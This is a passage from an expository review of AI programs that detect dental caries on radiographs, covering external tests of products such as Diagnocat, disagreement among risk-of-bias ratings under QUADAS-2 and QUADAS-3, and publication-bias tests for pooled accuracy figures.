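| Sensitivity | 46.3% | 57.4% | 52.7% |
| Specificity | 91.8% | 84.7% | 94.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.1% |
| False alarms per radiograph | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The AUC was practically the same in Taiwan and slightly lower in Brazil. So the program's ability to rank decayed teeth above sound ones survived the move to new patients, new machines and, in Taiwan, a new group of labellers. (The two dentists who labelled the Dutch images also labelled the Brazilian ones.)

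The cut-off did not transfer as well. In Brazil, sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points and specificity fell by 7. Because the cut-off was the same, the program must have given Brazilian teeth higher scores in general, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. A dentist there would have seen about four false alarms on each radiograph, compared with two in the Netherlands.

Wang and colleagues report no significant difference between the Dutch and foreign results for caries, but their statistical test was weak because it compared the Dutch result with the average of only two foreign results. The confidence interval for average specificity abroad ran from 80 to 99 per cent, so the test could have missed a large difference.

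The program also had little accuracy to lose, because even on Dutch images it missed more than half of the decayed teeth and five out of six of its flags were wrong. Caries was the only one of the eight findings on which it agreed with the reference diagnosis less than human readers agreed with one another. The use of panoramic images may be one reason, and the researchers also acknowledge that their training labels did not fully follow the diagnostic rules they later adopted. At every site, they excluded poor images and children with a mix of primary and permanent teeth, so the results apply only to transfer between sets of fairly clean adult radiographs.

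### How products do in outside tests

Outside researchers can test a finished product by running it on their own radiographs, and they have tested Diagnocat this way several times. In one test, Giannakopoulos and colleagues took radiographs from a university clinic in Cyprus, working backwards from a fixed date until they had 100 that met their criteria. This left them little room to pick favourable cases one by one, although the criteria excluded children and radiographs with overlapping teeth or poor exposure. They used a fixed version of the program and counted a finding as decay if Diagnocat gave it a probability of at least 50 per cent.

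*Análise da concordância de softwares de inteligência artificial* (Moura, 2026), a Brazilian doctoral thesis, compared Diagnocat with two other programs, Denti.AI and DIO, on the same 542 bitewings, using the consensus of three radiologists as the reference standard. The table compares the thesis's results for new approximal decay with those from Cyprus and with those for the web-based program that Garcia Cañas and colleagues tested, at that program's 50 per cent cut-off.

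| Program | Test | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnocat | Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 1,540 surfaces on 100 bitewings | Two specialists | 73% | 94% |
| Diagnocat | Moura, 542 bitewings | Three radiologists | 86–93% | 86–95% |
| Denti.AI | Moura, same bitewings | Three radiologists | 80–87% | 86–95% |
| DIO | Moura, same bitewings | Three radiologists | 39–67% | 97–98% |
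| Web-based program | Garcia Cañas and colleagues, 300 bitewings | Examination and radiograph; dentine lesions opened | 57% | 94% |

Moura gives a joint specificity range for Diagnocat and Denti.AI, and both DIO figures also cover two general dentists. The thesis's English summary gives DIO's sensitivity range as 40 to 60 per cent, so its exact figure is uncertain, but DIO was clearly less sensitive than the other two programs. Since all three were tested on the same images against the same reference standard, the gap must come from the programs or their cut-offs. DIO's higher specificity suggests that a stricter cut-off explains at least part of it.

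Diagnocat's two sensitivities on bitewings are at least 13 points apart, and Zadrożny and colleagues measured only 44 per cent in a small test on panoramic images. All three results are for the same brand, though perhaps for different versions of it. The gap between the bitewing studies does not necessarily mean that the program works worse in Cyprus, because Moura's higher score is harder to interpret, having been measured against a less consistent reference standard. Moura's three radiologists agreed on 90 to 92 per cent of their readings, but their kappa was only 0.34 to 0.63, against 0.81 for the specialists in Cyprus.

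Moura also measured detection of decay next to existing fillings, which many developers leave out. Diagnocat found 81 per cent of it and DIO 40 per cent. Specificity ranged from 94 to 97 per cent across the programs and dentists. Because such decay was uncommon, only about a third of the positive findings were correct.

Some of the Cyprus study's accuracy figures may be too low because of how it counted errors. It reports sensitivity of about 73 per cent for both enamel and dentine lesions, but predictive values of only 42 and 39 per cent. Diagnocat flagged 218 surfaces, yet the two tables by depth contain 347 flags in total. Both tables appear to include all 77 false alarms, which would make the predictive values by depth too low. The overall sensitivity may also be too low. The researchers required Diagnocat and the specialists to agree on a lesion's depth, so some of the 52 "missed" lesions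 may be ones that Diagnocat found but graded differently.

The highest scores for a named program come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Novel AI-Based Software in the Detection of Dental Caries*, the August 2026 test of Better Diagnostics Caries Assist (BDCA). The authors call the program "our BDCA software", so this may not be an independent evaluation. They tested it on images from seven makes of digital sensor, none of them used in training, and compared its results with those of a panel of radiologists.

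BDCA's sensitivity on bitewings was 89 per cent overall and ranged from 83 to 93 per cent between sensors. Specificity stayed above 98 per cent for every sensor. The sensors ranked differently on periapical radiographs. Dexis sensors were among the best on bitewings, with a sensitivity above 92 per cent, but had the lowest sensitivity on periapical radiographs, at 83 per cent. If hardware were the main cause of the variation, the same sensors should do badly on both kinds of image, so differences between patients or chance probably explain part of it. The result is encouraging, but it shows how BDCA performs on new hardware only for sensors that supplied no training images.

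Some of the BDCA paper's accuracy figures are hard to believe. It reports an AUC of 0.848 for the program on bitewings, with a sensitivity of 89.2 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. Any ROC curve through that sensitivity and specificity must enclose an area of at least 0.887, so the figures cannot all be right unless they are based on different cases. The paper also gives an AUC of 0.806 for the radiologists who set the reference standard, although anyone scored against their own diagnosis would get 1.

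### What local testing and retraining achieve

A clinic can test a program on its own radiographs by repeating the Cyprus study on a similar scale. The study's 100 bitewings contained 193 decayed surfaces, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity, corrected for clustering, ran from 66 to 80 per cent. A test of that size can distinguish a program that finds 73 per cent of lesions from one that finds 90 per cent, but not from one that finds 78 per cent. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many images. The clinic also needs at least two dentists to read the radiographs without seeing the program's output.

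With local results, the clinic or the vendor can adjust the cut-off, if the program makes its scores available. This would help in a case like Brazil's, where the ranking of teeth was nearly intact but the program flagged too many of them. It might also have helped in Lucknow, where sensitivity fell sharply but specificity did not fall. Krois and colleagues' four measures all depend on the cut-off, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss a different cut-off could have recovered.

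Retraining a program on a clinic's own radiographs can improve its results there but worsen them elsewhere. In the Lucknow experiment, F1 rose fastest when local images replaced the first 100 radiographs, or 20 per cent of the training set, and it kept rising up to full replacement. With full replacement, sensitivity rose from 22 to 40 per cent, but positive predictive value fell from 63 to 54 per cent. The same change lowered F1 by 3 points in Berlin, so a vendor that retrains a program for one group of clinics should test it again at the others.

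A clinic that buys a finished product usually cannot retrain it. If the vendor retrains it on the clinic's radiographs, the next local test needs radiographs from new patients, because the earlier ones are now training data.

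## What do risk-of-bias assessments find, and why do they disagree?

Systematic reviewers usually rate each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or analysis distorted the result. In reviews of AI caries detectors, one group rated 19 of 23 studies as low risk, while another rated all 28 of its studies as high risk. The groups assessed partly different studies, but they also used different tools, standards and ways of combining ratings. The high-risk ratings better fit the known weaknesses of these studies. But a high risk of bias is not evidence that the true accuracy is low.

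### How reviewers use QUADAS-2

A 2005 count found more than 90 tools for judging diagnostic studies. The most widely used is now QUADAS-2, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues presented in 2011. It has four domains, each with a few "signalling questions".

| Domain | What reviewers ask | Example from the caries studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers take patients consecutively or at random, and avoid unjustified exclusions? | Chen and colleagues used only bitewings that showed decay |
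| Index test | Did they run the test without knowing the diagnosis, and fix the cut-off beforehand? | Wang and colleagues chose their cut-off on a separate set of images |
| Reference standard | Is it likely to identify the disease correctly, and did the people applying it not know the test result? | In most studies, dentists read the same radiographs as the program |
| Flow and timing | Did all patients get the same reference standard, soon enough after the test, and did all enter the analysis? | Garcia Cañas and colleagues opened teeth to confirm dentine lesions, but not surfaces that looked sound |

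*Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure for Cochrane reviews. Reviewers answer each question "yes", "no" or "unclear", where "yes" is always the favourable answer, and then rate the domain as low, high or unclear risk. If every answer is "yes", they can rate the domain low risk. A "no" is a warning, but they may still choose "low" if they consider the flaw minor. They should write down in advance how the questions apply to their topic, test the form on at least five studies, and preferably have two people rate every study independently. Two careful teams can still rate the same study differently because the ratings depend heavily on judgement.

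### What QUADAS-3 changed

In February 2026, Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published *QUADAS-3*, which the team at the University of Bristol now recommends for new reviews. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then compare each real study with it. For approximal caries, an ideal trial might enrol every patient who needs bitewings over a certain period, run a fixed version of the program at a fixed cut-off, and verify every surface without relying on the radiograph. Such a trial may be impossible, but describing it gives reviewers a common standard.

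Reviewers using QUADAS-3 also rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the study as a whole. Wang and colleagues tested the same program on radiographs from three countries, so each country's sensitivity could receive its own rating.

An analysis domain replaces the flow and timing domain of QUADAS-2. Chaple Gil and colleagues used it to mark down studies that treated surfaces from one mouth as independent, a problem that none of the standard QUADAS-2 questions covers. Reviewers must now also record the reason for each judgement and give an overall rating. QUADAS-2 had no formal section for one, so reviewers combined the domain ratings in their own ways or left them separate.

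The developers tested the new tool on five papers, at a workshop, in interviews and in five reviews. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (2025) describes the feedback as generally positive and lists changes that users prompted, such as clearer wording. Positive feedback doesn't show that two teams using the tool would reach the same ratings.

### Reporting, bias and applicability

In October 2026, Kachmar and colleagues reviewed how dental AI studies are assessed. They separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the paper states what the researchers did, whether what they did could have distorted the result, and whether the result applies to the reader's patients.

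When a study leaves out details of its methods, reviewers can be unable to judge its risk of bias. In *Deep Learning-Based Dental Caries Diagnosis*, Lam and colleagues rated the reference standard "unclear" in 8 of 17 studies. According to Kachmar and colleagues, this was largely because the papers did not say whether the people making the reference diagnosis had seen the program's output, or how carefully they had made that diagnosis. Some of those eight studies may have been sound but poorly reported.

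Applicability depends on which patients the reader wants to know about. An unbiased test on adults' permanent teeth can still be a poor guide to accuracy on children's primary teeth. Bias and limited applicability are harder to tell apart when researchers leave out images. Keeping only obvious decay and clearly healthy teeth can inflate the measured accuracy, which is bias, whereas leaving out only unreadable images limits where the result applies.

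Even experienced reviewers sometimes misunderstand applicability. In *Developing a framework for assessing the applicability of the target condition*, Tomlinson, Holmes and colleagues examined 50 Cochrane reviews in which at least one study's reference standard was rated a high concern for applicability. The reasons given in seven reviews showed a misunderstanding of the concept, and 21 reviews gave too little information to judge.

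### The ratings side by side

Risk-of-bias ratings differ widely between two 2025 reviews of caries detection. In *Applications of AI-based deep learning models for detecting dental caries*, Noor Uddin and colleagues assessed studies of images taken inside the mouth and rated most of them at low risk of bias. Horvath, Gjerdet and Shi assessed studies of bitewings and, according to *From remote screening to precision prevention*, rated every study at high risk in at least one domain.

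| Review | Images | Tool | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues | Radiographs, photographs, light-based images | QUADAS-2 | 11 of 42 low in every domain |
| Albano and colleagues | Radiographs | QUADAS-2 | "Most" of 20 low |
| Ammar and Kühnisch | Bitewings | Their own | Most of 14 unclear or high |
| Noor Uddin and colleagues | Images taken inside the mouth | Modified QUADAS | 19 of 23 low, 4 high |
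| Horvath and colleagues, from *From remote screening to precision prevention* | Bitewings | QUADAS-2 | 23 of 23 high in at least one domain |
| Chaple Gil and colleagues | Radiographs, photographs, scans | QUADAS-3 | 28 of 28 high overall |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the ratings for the four domains are combined. If 70 per cent of studies were rated low risk in each domain, and the ratings were independent, only 24 per cent (0.7⁴) would be low in all four, close to the 26 per cent that Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues found. The same ratings could therefore support both "most ratings were low" and "only a quarter of the studies were low throughout". Albano and colleagues write that most studies had a low risk but give no number or rule for combining the domains, so their result may be closer to Mohammad-Rahimi's than it looks.

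The counting rule cannot explain the gap between the most extreme results. Horvath and colleagues gave every study at least one high-risk rating, while Noor Uddin and colleagues found only four high-risk studies in a set of the same size.

### Did the reviewers assess different studies?

Kachmar and colleagues stress that these reviews cover overlapping but different sets of studies, and that nobody can isolate the causes of the disagreement without rating the same studies again. Some sets may deserve better ratings, for example if their images are photographs, because a dentist can check the photographed surfaces by examining the patient. This is much harder for the hidden surfaces that a bitewing shows.

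That is unlikely to be the main explanation, though. Chaple Gil and colleagues rated all six of the studies that used photographs taken in the mouth as high risk, but these were only six of the 28 they assessed. At least two studies, the randomized experiments by Devlin and colleagues and by Mertens and colleagues, appear in both this review and the older one by Albano and colleagues. Chaple Gil and colleagues rated both experiments high risk, even though randomization is usually a strength. Albano and colleagues praised the Mertens experiment for its randomized design and named its small set of 20 bitewings as its main drawback.

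### Did they change the tool?

Reitsma and colleagues allow reviewers to add questions to QUADAS-2 where a topic needs them. Reviewers of AI studies have good reason to do so, since the standard questions do not mention data leakage. But each adaptation makes ratings harder to compare across reviews, and adaptations do not consistently make ratings harsher or milder. Ammar and Kühnisch made their own tool and rated studies harshly, while Noor Uddin and colleagues modified an existing one and rated them mildly.

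An adapted assessment tool can make it impossible to rate a study as having a high risk of bias. *Automated Detection of Periodontal Bone Loss in Two-Dimensional (2D) Radiographs*, a review of AI for gum disease, used only the categories "low" and "unclear", and put studies with a potential risk of bias in the same group as those with too little information.

Reviews can also name the same tool without assessing studies in the same way. Lam and colleagues call their tool QUADAS-AI and describe questions about patient overlap, cut-offs and image processing. QUADAS-AI's developers announced it in 2021 and published a plan for it in 2024, but Kachmar and colleagues found no finished version when they searched on 30 September 2026. Lam and colleagues' questions are sensible, but their ratings are not comparable with those of other teams that say they used QUADAS-AI.

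### Were some reviewers too lenient?

Some published risk-of-bias judgments are plainly lenient. *Application and performance of artificial intelligence-based models*, a review of AI for disease around the roots of teeth, treated the risk from patient selection as minimal because all the studies used data from patients. Under QUADAS-2, that risk depends on how researchers chose the patients, and almost any clinical study would pass if using patient data were enough.

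In their caries review, Albano and colleagues note that not all of the 20 included studies reported how caries was defined, and they later call the overall quality of the studies limited. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with a low risk of bias in most of the studies. The review's inclusion criteria also specified expert dentists' reading of radiographs as the reference test, so the reviewers had little reason to mark a study down for using it.

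The same may be true of the harshest review. Chaple Gil and colleagues rated the target condition domain, which now covers the reference standard, as high risk in only 6 of 28 estimates. Their criteria also accepted experts' readings of images as the reference standard. A weak reference standard could change what an accuracy figure means more than any other flaw, but it accounts for few of their high-risk ratings.

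Horvath and colleagues found high risk especially in patient selection, the index test and the reference standard. Chaple Gil and colleagues found it mainly in the analysis (25 of 28 studies) and the participants (22), and rarely in the index test (5). Both groups rated every study at high risk of bias overall, but for largely different reasons. This may be partly because they used different assessment tools, but it is also a reason not to assume that the harshest rating is correct.

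### Is QUADAS-3 simply stricter?

The newer tool is probably stricter for caries studies, because so many of them ignore clustering. But reviews that used the older tool, QUADAS-2, also gave poor ratings. Horvath and colleagues rated every study high risk in at least one domain. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in periapical radiography*, which covers several dental diseases, rated only four of 47 studies low risk.

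Chaple Gil and colleagues rated 22 of the 28 estimates at high risk of bias in the participants domain. If one high-risk domain is enough for a high overall rating, those 22 would have been rated high regardless of the analysis domain, so that domain can have decided the overall rating for at most six estimates.

Differences in tools and leniency both seem to contribute to the disagreement. The mildest ratings deserve the least weight, because the studies' hand-picked images and reliance on dentists' labels are documented. To find out how much tools and leniency each contribute, independent teams would have to rate the same studies with both tools and record their answers before discussing them. Chaple Gil and colleagues' ratings were not independent in this way, because two reviewers checked a completed form against the original papers instead of each filling in a blank one. The review also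 gives no measure of agreement, and another team might have passed some of the 28.

### Is a tool useful if every study fails?

When all studies receive the same rating, it cannot help a reader choose between them. Reviewers often compare accuracy in low-risk and high-risk studies to see whether the weaker ones report better results, but they cannot do so here because there is no low-risk group. The five external tests in Chaple Gil and colleagues' review received the same overall rating as the internal ones, although external testing is a harder and more useful check.

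Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to compare studies with an ideal trial, and it may be that none comes close. In that case, it is correct to give them all the same rating. Readers can use that result to judge whether this literature can supply a dependable benchmark, though not to identify the best study in it.

The individual ratings behind the overall one vary. Of the 112 domain ratings (four for each of 28 estimates), 58 were high risk and the other 54 were low risk or lacked information. Concern about applicability was high for 17 estimates and low for eight, and the other three had too little information to judge. A dentist comparing studies would learn more from these ratings than from the overall one, especially about the eight estimates that fit the review question well despite their flaws.

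The flaws also have different consequences. Ignoring clustering can make the confidence interval too narrow without biasing the sensitivity. Reitsma and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, but their definition of bias includes systematic errors in the conclusions drawn from a result. An interval that is too narrow can therefore count as bias, because it leads to overconfident conclusions. Researchers who know which surfaces came from which patient can correct the interval by reanalysing their data, but if they selected unusually clear cases, they need new images.

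Readers can't use a risk-of-bias rating to work out how many percentage points to subtract from a reported sensitivity. Reitsma and colleagues point out that bias can make a test look better or worse, and that its size is often impossible to predict. Only a few research projects have compared diagnostic studies with and without a particular flaw, and for many flaws the evidence consists of individual cases and theoretical reasoning.

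Poor ratings are also common in diagnostic research outside AI, which makes them less surprising in caries AI studies but no less important. *High and unclear risk of bias assessments are predominant* examined 4,133 ratings of 1,045 diagnostic studies in Cochrane reviews from 2015 and 2016, and found that "high" and "unclear" predominated.

### What the newer checklists can show

Several groups have written or updated guidance for AI studies since 2021. Most of it concerns reporting, and only some of it concerns bias.

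| Instrument | Main use | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | Reporting of AI in medical imaging, 44 items | Whether a paper describes the model, its development and its data | Whether the methods were sound |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting of AI accuracy studies | Whether a paper states where the data came from, which version ran and how its output became a diagnosis | Whether those choices distorted the accuracy |
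| Dental AI checklist (2021) | Reporting of AI in dental research, 31 items | Whether a paper describes the labellers, their calibration and the definition of the disease | Whether the labels were right |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Bias and applicability of prediction models | Whether problems such as data leakage threaten a model's development or evaluation | Whether a study of a diagnostic test at a fixed cut-off was sound, which is a task for QUADAS-3 |
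| QUADAS-AI (unfinished) | Bias in AI accuracy studies | Nothing standardized yet | Whether two teams using the name applied the same criteria |

Reviewers can misuse a reporting checklist by turning it into a score. CLAIM was not designed for scoring, and Kachmar and colleagues describe how such scores mislead. Marking an item "not applicable" raises the percentage even though the paper hasn't changed. CLAIM, STARD-AI and the dental checklist also overlap, so adding their scores together can penalize one omission three times. Researchers' statements that they followed CLAIM are weak evidence that they did, because an analysis of papers citing it found that many supplied no completed checklist.

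Kachmar and colleagues propose that reviewers choose the tool according to what each study measured. Reviewers would use QUADAS-3 if researchers reported sensitivity and specificity for caries on bitewings, but PROBAST+AI would fit better if they predicted which patients will develop caries within three years. Because a Dice coefficient, such as Kim and colleagues' 0.95, does not estimate diagnostic accuracy, reviewers would describe the methods behind it without rating the risk of bias. If a study outlines lesions and separately tests whether the program detects them, reviewers would describe the outlining methods and rate the detection test for bias.

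Some reviews use assessment tools designed for other kinds of research. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Treatment Planning and Diagnostic Decision-Making* applied ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomized studies of treatments, and rated every study at low risk of bias overall, although none gave enough information to judge confounding (the mixing of a treatment's effect with other differences between patients). Lam and colleagues gave ten radiograph studies an average of 74.4 per cent on the Radiomics Quality Score. That score was designed for research that extracts and selects numerical features from images in separate steps, so Kachmar and colleagues advise against treating the percentage as a general measure of quality for networks that learn directly from the image.

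Kachmar and colleagues' proposal would make it easier to see why two reviews disagree, because reviewers would have to state which tool they used for each result and what they changed. The team has not yet tested whether different reviewers would choose the same tool for the same study.

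## Are weaker results missing from the published record?

Some weaker results are probably missing, but nobody knows how many, or how much they would lower the pooled accuracy figures for AI caries detectors. Researchers may never publish a disappointing study, may publish it without its worst figures, or may try several networks and present the one that scored best. Weak results can also be lost when reviewers need complete 2 × 2 tables and have to exclude every study without one. Arzani and colleagues tested their pooled studies for publication bias and concluded that it existed, but the tests they used often indicate bias where there is none when applied to accuracy data.

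### Do disappointing accuracy studies stay unpublished?

Treatment trials are more likely to be published if their results are statistically significant. Accuracy studies may be less prone to this, because most report a sensitivity and a specificity without testing a hypothesis. In *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016) examined whether higher accuracy was linked to faster publication in 756 published studies from many areas of medicine. They scored each study by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Studies in the upper half were published a median of 22 months after the researchers finished recruiting patients, compared with 27 months for the lower half.

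The delay came before submission, and journals handled both groups about equally fast, so researchers seem slower to write up weak results. But the correlation was weak, and a sample of published studies can't show how many others were never published.

Conference abstracts give a better view of unpublished work, because one can check which became full papers. Cherpak, Korevaar and colleagues followed 405 abstracts of diagnostic accuracy studies from two large radiology meetings (*Reporting bias in imaging research*). Within five years, 71 per cent had become full papers, with a mean Youden's index of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the rest. Even this small difference is doubtful, because the team's final analysis found no association between accuracy and publication, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers ask*. Brazzelli, Lewis and colleagues also found no such association among stroke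 abstracts (*No evidence of bias in the process of publication*).

None of this research concerns caries AI, where selective publication could be more common. *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)* (Kocak, Bulut and colleagues, 2023) examined 149 papers from a neighbouring field, the computer analysis of numerical image features, and found that leading radiology journals strongly favoured positive results. Caries researchers can also drop a project easily, because a team that tests a network on archived radiographs recruits no patients and usually doesn't have to register the study beforehand. In 2014 the main medical journals required advance registration for trials but not for accuracy studies, according to *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues, 2014). Without a registered plan, readers can't tell whether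 a study went unpublished or whether a published paper left out some of its planned results.

### What Arzani and colleagues' tests found

Reviewers usually use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. Each study is a point, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster at the top, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results were never published, one bottom corner of the funnel will be empty.

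Egger's test checks for this lopsidedness by fitting a line to the studies' results against their standard errors, which measure imprecision. Begg's test ranks the studies by result and by imprecision and checks whether the two rankings correlate. Trim-and-fill estimates which results are missing. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, then restores them, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average.

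Both tests were significant for all three measures in Arzani and colleagues' pool:

| Measure | Egger's slope | Egger's p-value | Studies added | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | −3.2 | 0.001 | 6 | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | −3.1 | 0.002 | 0 | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Log diagnostic odds ratio | +6.4 | below 0.001 | 6 | 4.37 | 3.91 |

If the correction is right, including the missing studies would lower sensitivity by about three percentage points, to 82 per cent, and the odds ratio by more than a third. That sensitivity would still be respectable, so the reviewers' conclusion would still hold.

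### Why the tests give false alarms

The tests assume that a study's result and its standard error are unrelated unless something is missing. This is false for accuracy measures, because both come from the same four counts. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 decayed and 100 sound surfaces, and nobody suppresses anything:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Standard error of sensitivity | Log diagnostic odds ratio | Standard error of log odds ratio |
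|---|---|---|---|
| 80% each | 4.0 points | 2.77 | 0.35 |
| 95% each | 2.2 points | 5.89 | 0.65 |

The studies are the same size, but the better detector has the less precise odds ratio. The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN), so it grows when the detector makes few errors. Sensitivity, by contrast, is more precise when it is higher, because a percentage close to 100 has little room to vary. In a collection of such studies, Egger's slope would tend to be positive for the odds ratio and negative for sensitivity and specificity, even if every study were published.

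Arzani and colleagues' slopes have these signs. Their negative slope for sensitivity means the less precise results tended to be lower. If researchers had suppressed small studies with poor sensitivity, the remaining small studies should have shown higher sensitivity than the large ones. Trim-and-fill nevertheless treated low sensitivities as missing, so its result is opposite in direction to that of Egger's test.

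Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, simulated meta-analyses of accuracy studies and found that Egger's and Begg's tests gave too many false alarms at typical odds ratios. They proposed replacing the standard error with a measure based on the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 4 × diseased × sound / (diseased + sound)

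This effective sample size adjusts for unequal groups, unlike the earlier one, which adjusted for clustering. It does not depend on how many errors the detector made. Both detectors in the table have an effective sample size of 200. Bayraktar and Ayan's 2,700 surfaces count as about 1,290 because so few of them were decayed. Deeks' test, as reviewers now call it, checks whether the log odds ratio changes with one divided by the square root of the effective sample size.

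Whether a review finds signs of missing studies often depends on which test it uses. van Enst and colleagues found that published reviews reported a significant result in 16 of 43 uses of Egger's test, but in only one of 15 uses of Deeks' test. When they ran both tests on the same 92 meta-analyses, the results agreed for 66 per cent of them, which was no better than chance. Nobody knows which of those meta-analyses had missing studies, but the simulations suggest that many of the extra significant results from Egger's test were false positives.

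Real differences between studies can also make a funnel plot lopsided. If small teams tested their networks on clear bitewings and large ones used panoramic images, the small studies would report higher accuracy even if no results were missing. *Accuracy of ophthalmic referral diagnoses by non-ophthalmologists in acute eye care*, a plan for a review of eye referrals, lists case mix, setting and referral threshold as possible causes of such differences. Arzani and colleagues pooled results from five kinds of image. They also entered some studies more than once, so the pool seems to contain 33 results from 20 studies, and the tests treat each result as a separate study.

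Deeks' test would not settle whether studies are missing either. Deeks and colleagues found that every test they tried, including their own, often misses real asymmetry when odds ratios vary between studies, as they do here. Chaple Gil and colleagues therefore did not run such a test on their small, mixed set of studies. The significant results in Arzani and colleagues' review are weak evidence of missing studies, though a non-significant result would not have been strong evidence against them. The adjusted sensitivity of 81.8 per cent is not a better estimate than the unadjusted 85.0 per cent.

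### How much the best of several networks gains by luck

When a study tested several networks, Ammar and Kühnisch pooled only the best one. This favors networks that scored well partly by chance, so it probably raised their average somewhat.

Suppose five networks would each find 85 per cent of decay in the long run, and researchers test them on 126 decayed cases, the number in Panyarak and colleagues' test. Each measured sensitivity would have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 126), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring network would appear to find nearly 89 per cent of decay, about 3.7 points above its true sensitivity.

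The gain is smaller for networks tested on the same images, because they share errors. If the correlation between their scores is r, it shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

| Equally good networks tried | Average gain, independent scores | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

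These gains apply when researchers choose the network with the highest sensitivity on the test images. If they choose by overall accuracy, chance raises sensitivity less and also raises specificity. If they choose the network on separate images and then test only that one, the gain disappears. Readers often can't tell how many networks a team tried, because a paper doesn't have to mention the rejected ones.

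The same problem affects claims that one network beats another. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80 per cent claimed that a new method outperformed others, but only 13 per cent of the classification papers supported this with a significance test. The typical lead was one percentage point of accuracy, or five images in a typical test set of 500.

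How reliable such a lead is depends on how often the two networks are right about the same images. Suppose one scores 90 per cent and the other 89 per cent on 500 images. If both are right on 85 per cent of the images, there is roughly a 23 per cent chance that the higher-scoring network is not truly better. That chance falls to about 10 per cent if both are right on 88 per cent, because they disagree less often.

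Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the chance that a published comparison wrongly claims one network beats another. The papers did not report the overlap between networks, so the estimates used values from other datasets. The chance exceeded 5 per cent in 86 per cent of classification papers, and 30 per cent in more than half of them. These figures concern rankings, so a paper that wrongly claims its network beats a rival by one point may still report that network's accuracy correctly to within a few points.

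A weaker result can also drop out of a review when a paper reports several tests of one network. Ammar and Kühnisch cite Bayraktar and Ayan's study as the only one of their 14 that also tested its network on outside data, where it did worse. Ammar and Kühnisch followed their own rules and pooled the counts from the internal test, so their pooled sensitivity does not reflect the weaker result.

### Why most studies never reach the average

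Arzani and colleagues could use only 20 of 137 studies, or 15 per cent, even though they allowed missing counts to be reconstructed from other figures, such as sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Chaple Gil and colleagues call their twelve studies with exact counts an "availability sample", because inclusion depended partly on how studies reported their results.

Counts can be missing for reasons other than researchers hiding a poor result. Ammar and Kühnisch wrote to the researchers behind the sounder studies and received unpublished counts for three. They could use only one set, because the other two had no true negatives. Van Leemput, Keustermans and Mollemans (2024), in *Statistical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Dental Anomaly Detection*, avoided this problem by dividing their 218 test images into 1,346 teeth.

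The excluded studies could have better or worse results than the included ones. Teams that report full counts may be more careful and get more modest scores, or they may be more willing to report everything when their results are good. Reviewers could partly check this by comparing accuracy or sensitivity across the two groups, since many of the excluded papers report at least one of these.

The searches also leave gaps. Arzani and colleagues accepted only papers in English, as did Ammar and Kühnisch. It is unclear whether this matters, since van Enst and colleagues knew of no evidence on language bias in accuracy research. Arzani and colleagues also took their primary studies from earlier reviews, so they missed any studies those reviews had missed.

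A more likely problem is that reviews leave out conference papers, a main outlet for AI research. Ammar and Kühnisch excluded them, along with theses and other work outside journals, and acknowledge that the excluded work includes several relevant publications. Chaple Gil and colleagues planned to search IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database, but lacked access. They also did not search preprints or trial registers. Such searches can overlook work like Moura's thesis, which found that DIO missed much of the decay but also contains some of Diagnocat's best results.

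*How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* reports that only 37 per cent of conference abstracts across biomedicine become full papers, so waiting for journal versions would still leave many results missing.

### Do developers report better results?

A company that sells a caries detector has an interest in a high score. Arzani and colleagues pooled studies that included tests of two commercial programs, AssistDent and Diagnocat. Van Leemput and colleagues all worked for the dental company Envista, tested a program they had developed there, and took the test images from the company's database.

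The company's researchers still reported that the program had a precision of only 47 per cent, averaged over caries and five other findings, so more than half of its marks were wrong. Its average sensitivity was 82 per cent. Company authorship is a reason to check how the researchers chose the images and the cut-off, but it isn't evidence that they hid anything.

University researchers also have an interest in good results when they test their own network. Ammar and Kühnisch accepted only papers that developed a model, so all 14 studies in their review report on the researchers' own work. Independent tests of finished products, such as the one by Garcia Cañas and colleagues, did not qualify.

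None of these three reviews compares developers' results with those of outsiders, or company-funded studies with the rest, so the size of any effect on caries figures is unknown. The BDCA team's score for its own program was higher than Diagnocat's score in the Cyprus test, but the programs, patients and labellers all differed, so the gap doesn't measure that effect. In a fair check, outsiders would run the version the developer tested, at the same cut-off, on the developer's test images and then on new ones. The first run would show whether the published score can be reproduced, and the second would show whether it depended on the developer's choice of images.

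## Can the studies be pooled, and are the reviews themselves sound?

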